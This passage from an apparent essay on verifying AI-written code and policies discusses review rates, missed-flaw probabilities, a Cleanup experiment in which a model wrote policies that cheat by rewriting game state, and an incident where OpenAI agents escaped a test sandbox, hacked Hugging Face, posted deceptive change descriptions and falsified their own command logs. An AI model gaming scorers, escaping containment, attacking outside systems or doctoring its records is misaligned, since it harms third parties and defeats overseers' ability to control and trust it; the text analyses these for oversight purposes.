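The first two rows are relative to early 2025. If the percentages have roughly the same starting point, then for every 100 pull requests before the change, 11 had no human review. There would now be 310 pull requests, with 99 unreviewed, which is nine times as many unreviewed as before. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

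The share of changes that the company later undid stayed flat, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A flat rate is weak evidence about hidden flaws, because engineers undo a change only after they notice a problem. The study also covers just one company, which sold business software and was unusually keen on AI. A team responsible for a few robot policies might review them much more carefully.

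*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Review was rarest for "fleet operators", those with at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. Another person reviewed about 50% of their changes in early 2024, but that share later fell below 30%. The volume of changes may therefore reduce review more than AI authorship does.

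AI reviewers can take over some of this work, but they miss flaws too. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether language models could recognize flaws in 89 pieces of their own code that a constraint solver had proved vulnerable. The models called 70 of them (79%) vulnerable. Because all 89 were vulnerable, a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. The flaws were also accidental, and there would be little reason to trust a model's review of code in which it had planted a flaw on purpose.

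### Small chances over many updates

Even an excellent reviewer will probably miss a flaw over a long series of updates. Suppose each of 20 updates contains one flaw, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The probability of finding all 20 is 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, so the probability of missing at least one is 0.88. On average, the reviewer will miss two.

Adding a second reviewer who also finds 90% of flaws would cut the share missed from 10% to 1% if the two reviewers' misses were independent. The chance that at least one of the 20 flaws gets past both would then be 0.18. But two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, as do two copies of the same language model, so the real improvement would be smaller.

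The builder's response to finding a flaw matters even more. The figure of 0.88 assumes that the builder repairs each flaw and keeps using the same generator. If the builder stops using the generator after finding a planted flaw, a flaw gets through only if the reviewer misses the first one, which has a probability of 0.10. The builder would therefore probably soon stop using a generator that keeps planting flaws.

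This policy works only if the builder can tell a planted flaw from an honest mistake. Generated code contains many honest mistakes, and a builder who dropped a generator after each one would soon have none left. Telling the two apart is difficult because the reviewer sees the same faulty line in either case. The Underhanded C Contest illustrates the problem, since it favors planted flaws that could pass as honest mistakes.

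### Cheating that shows in the code

Reading the code works better for finding policies that exploit a fault in the environment or the scorer. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write Python policies for Cleanup, a game in which ten agents collect apples beside a river. The apples grow back only if the river is clean enough, and an agent loses one point of reward each time it fires a cleaning beam. All the agents benefit if some of them clean, but each would earn more by leaving that work to the others.

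Each policy receives the running game so that it can look up where the apples and the other agents are. It is supposed to return an action, but it can also change the game because it has the game itself and not a copy. An automatic check blocks policies that open files or use the network, but it doesn't distinguish code that looks up an apple's position from code that changes it.

Gallego found no evidence of cheating in the ordinary experiments. He then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it wrote five policies that passed the automatic check and a short trial run. The table shows the reward of one cheating agent among nine simple agents that walk to the nearest apple and never clean.

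| What the policy did to the game | Reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing (honest play) | 17 |
| Moved its own agent directly onto apples | 34 |
| Removed the other agents from play | 103 |
| Deleted the waste in the river | 765 |
| Made apples appear | 999 |
| Combined several of these | 1,000 |

A builder who looked only at scores might have chosen one of these policies. When the cheating policy made apples appear, everyone could eat them, so the group's combined reward per step rose to 5.99, compared with an average of 2.75 for the best set-up without cheating. The measure of how long apples remained available also improved.

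The cheating is visible in the code because this policy contains an instruction that writes to the list of apples, which a legitimate policy would only read. A reviewer who knows that a policy should only return an action can look for such instructions. The weights of a neural network trained to exploit a game would contain no comparable line.

This is only partly reassuring. Gallego did not test whether human reviewers would spot the cheating, and he asked for policies that cheat, but not for ones that hide it well. A Python program can also change an object under a different name from the one it arrived with, which makes the change harder to find by searching the text. Using code also made this form of cheating possible, since a neural policy that returns only the number of an action cannot rewrite the game. Gallego mentions standard remedies, such as giving the policy a read-only version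 of the game, which would remove the need to rely on a reader to catch this kind of cheating.

Exploits that use only permitted actions are harder to see. Suppose a faulty simulator throws a robot forward whenever its knee reaches an angle of 1.37. A policy that exploits this fault would contain 1.37 among dozens of other constants. Only a reader who knew about the fault, or who wondered why the policy kept returning to that angle, would recognise the exploit.

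### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents acted by writing commands and sent each other messages in text, so people could in principle have read almost everything they did. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) shows how long it took before anyone understood what was happening:

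- **May 26:** An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that they weren't allowed.
- **June 27:** A security alert led responders to the hacking test and to agents' use of a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **July 5:** Another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later.
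- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.
- **July 20:** After a new alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised the significance of the agents' messages. According to Axios's summary of the company's account in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Some people had seen part of the evidence, so a failure to look doesn't fully explain what went wrong.

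OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on this work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

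The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' commands and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, or word fragments. If the average were one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check fully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them but could not rule this out. In one episode, an attacking agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the AI agent that analysed the episode did not make clear that this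 was deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning but still had to infer why the agents attacked. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents were looking for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal answers, which fits what the agents wrote.

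In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands. The cases that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they may have missed more skillful ones, so a log of an agent's programs is good evidence only if the agent can't change it.

The incident is an extreme case of an agent that writes new code at every step. A reader who checked one command would have learned little about the next, which might depend on a message another agent had just posted. The circumstances were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and most of the activity came from a research model it didn't intend to release. OpenAI argues that its product guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

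The investigators could still use the readable records afterwards to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and to work out how the attack had developed. They could not have done this with a system that produced only motor commands. But the records did not prevent the attack, because nobody read enough of them in time or acted on what they had read.

### What a proof adds

A checked proof doesn't depend on who wrote the code or how carefully someone read it. Proof checking is also more reliable than human review over many updates, because a tool can repeat the check on all 20 versions and reject any it can't verify. The chance of missing a violation therefore doesn't grow with each version, provided that the tool works correctly and the environment model behind any proof about outcomes stays accurate.

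A proof covers only the stated property. In Cleanup, for example, someone could prove that a policy always returns an action numbered from 0 to 8. All five cheating policies might pass, because they cheated by changing the game while still returning ordinary actions. Requiring a proof that the policy changes only its own variables would have excluded all five, but someone would have had to think of that property first.

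Anyone who relies on a proof therefore has to read the specification as suspiciously as the code. If the generator also wrote the specification, it may have left out a property that its program violates. The specification is often much shorter than the program, so reading it is a better use of a reviewer's time. Thompson's warning also still applies, because a proof about source code doesn't cover a compiler or library that changes what the machine runs.

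When an agent writes code at every step, a tool would have to finish a proof about each program before it runs, so proving limits on the primitives and the harness is usually more practical. Those limits work only if the agent has no other way to act. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to have no open route to the internet, but they found one through software that OpenAI had provided for another purpose.
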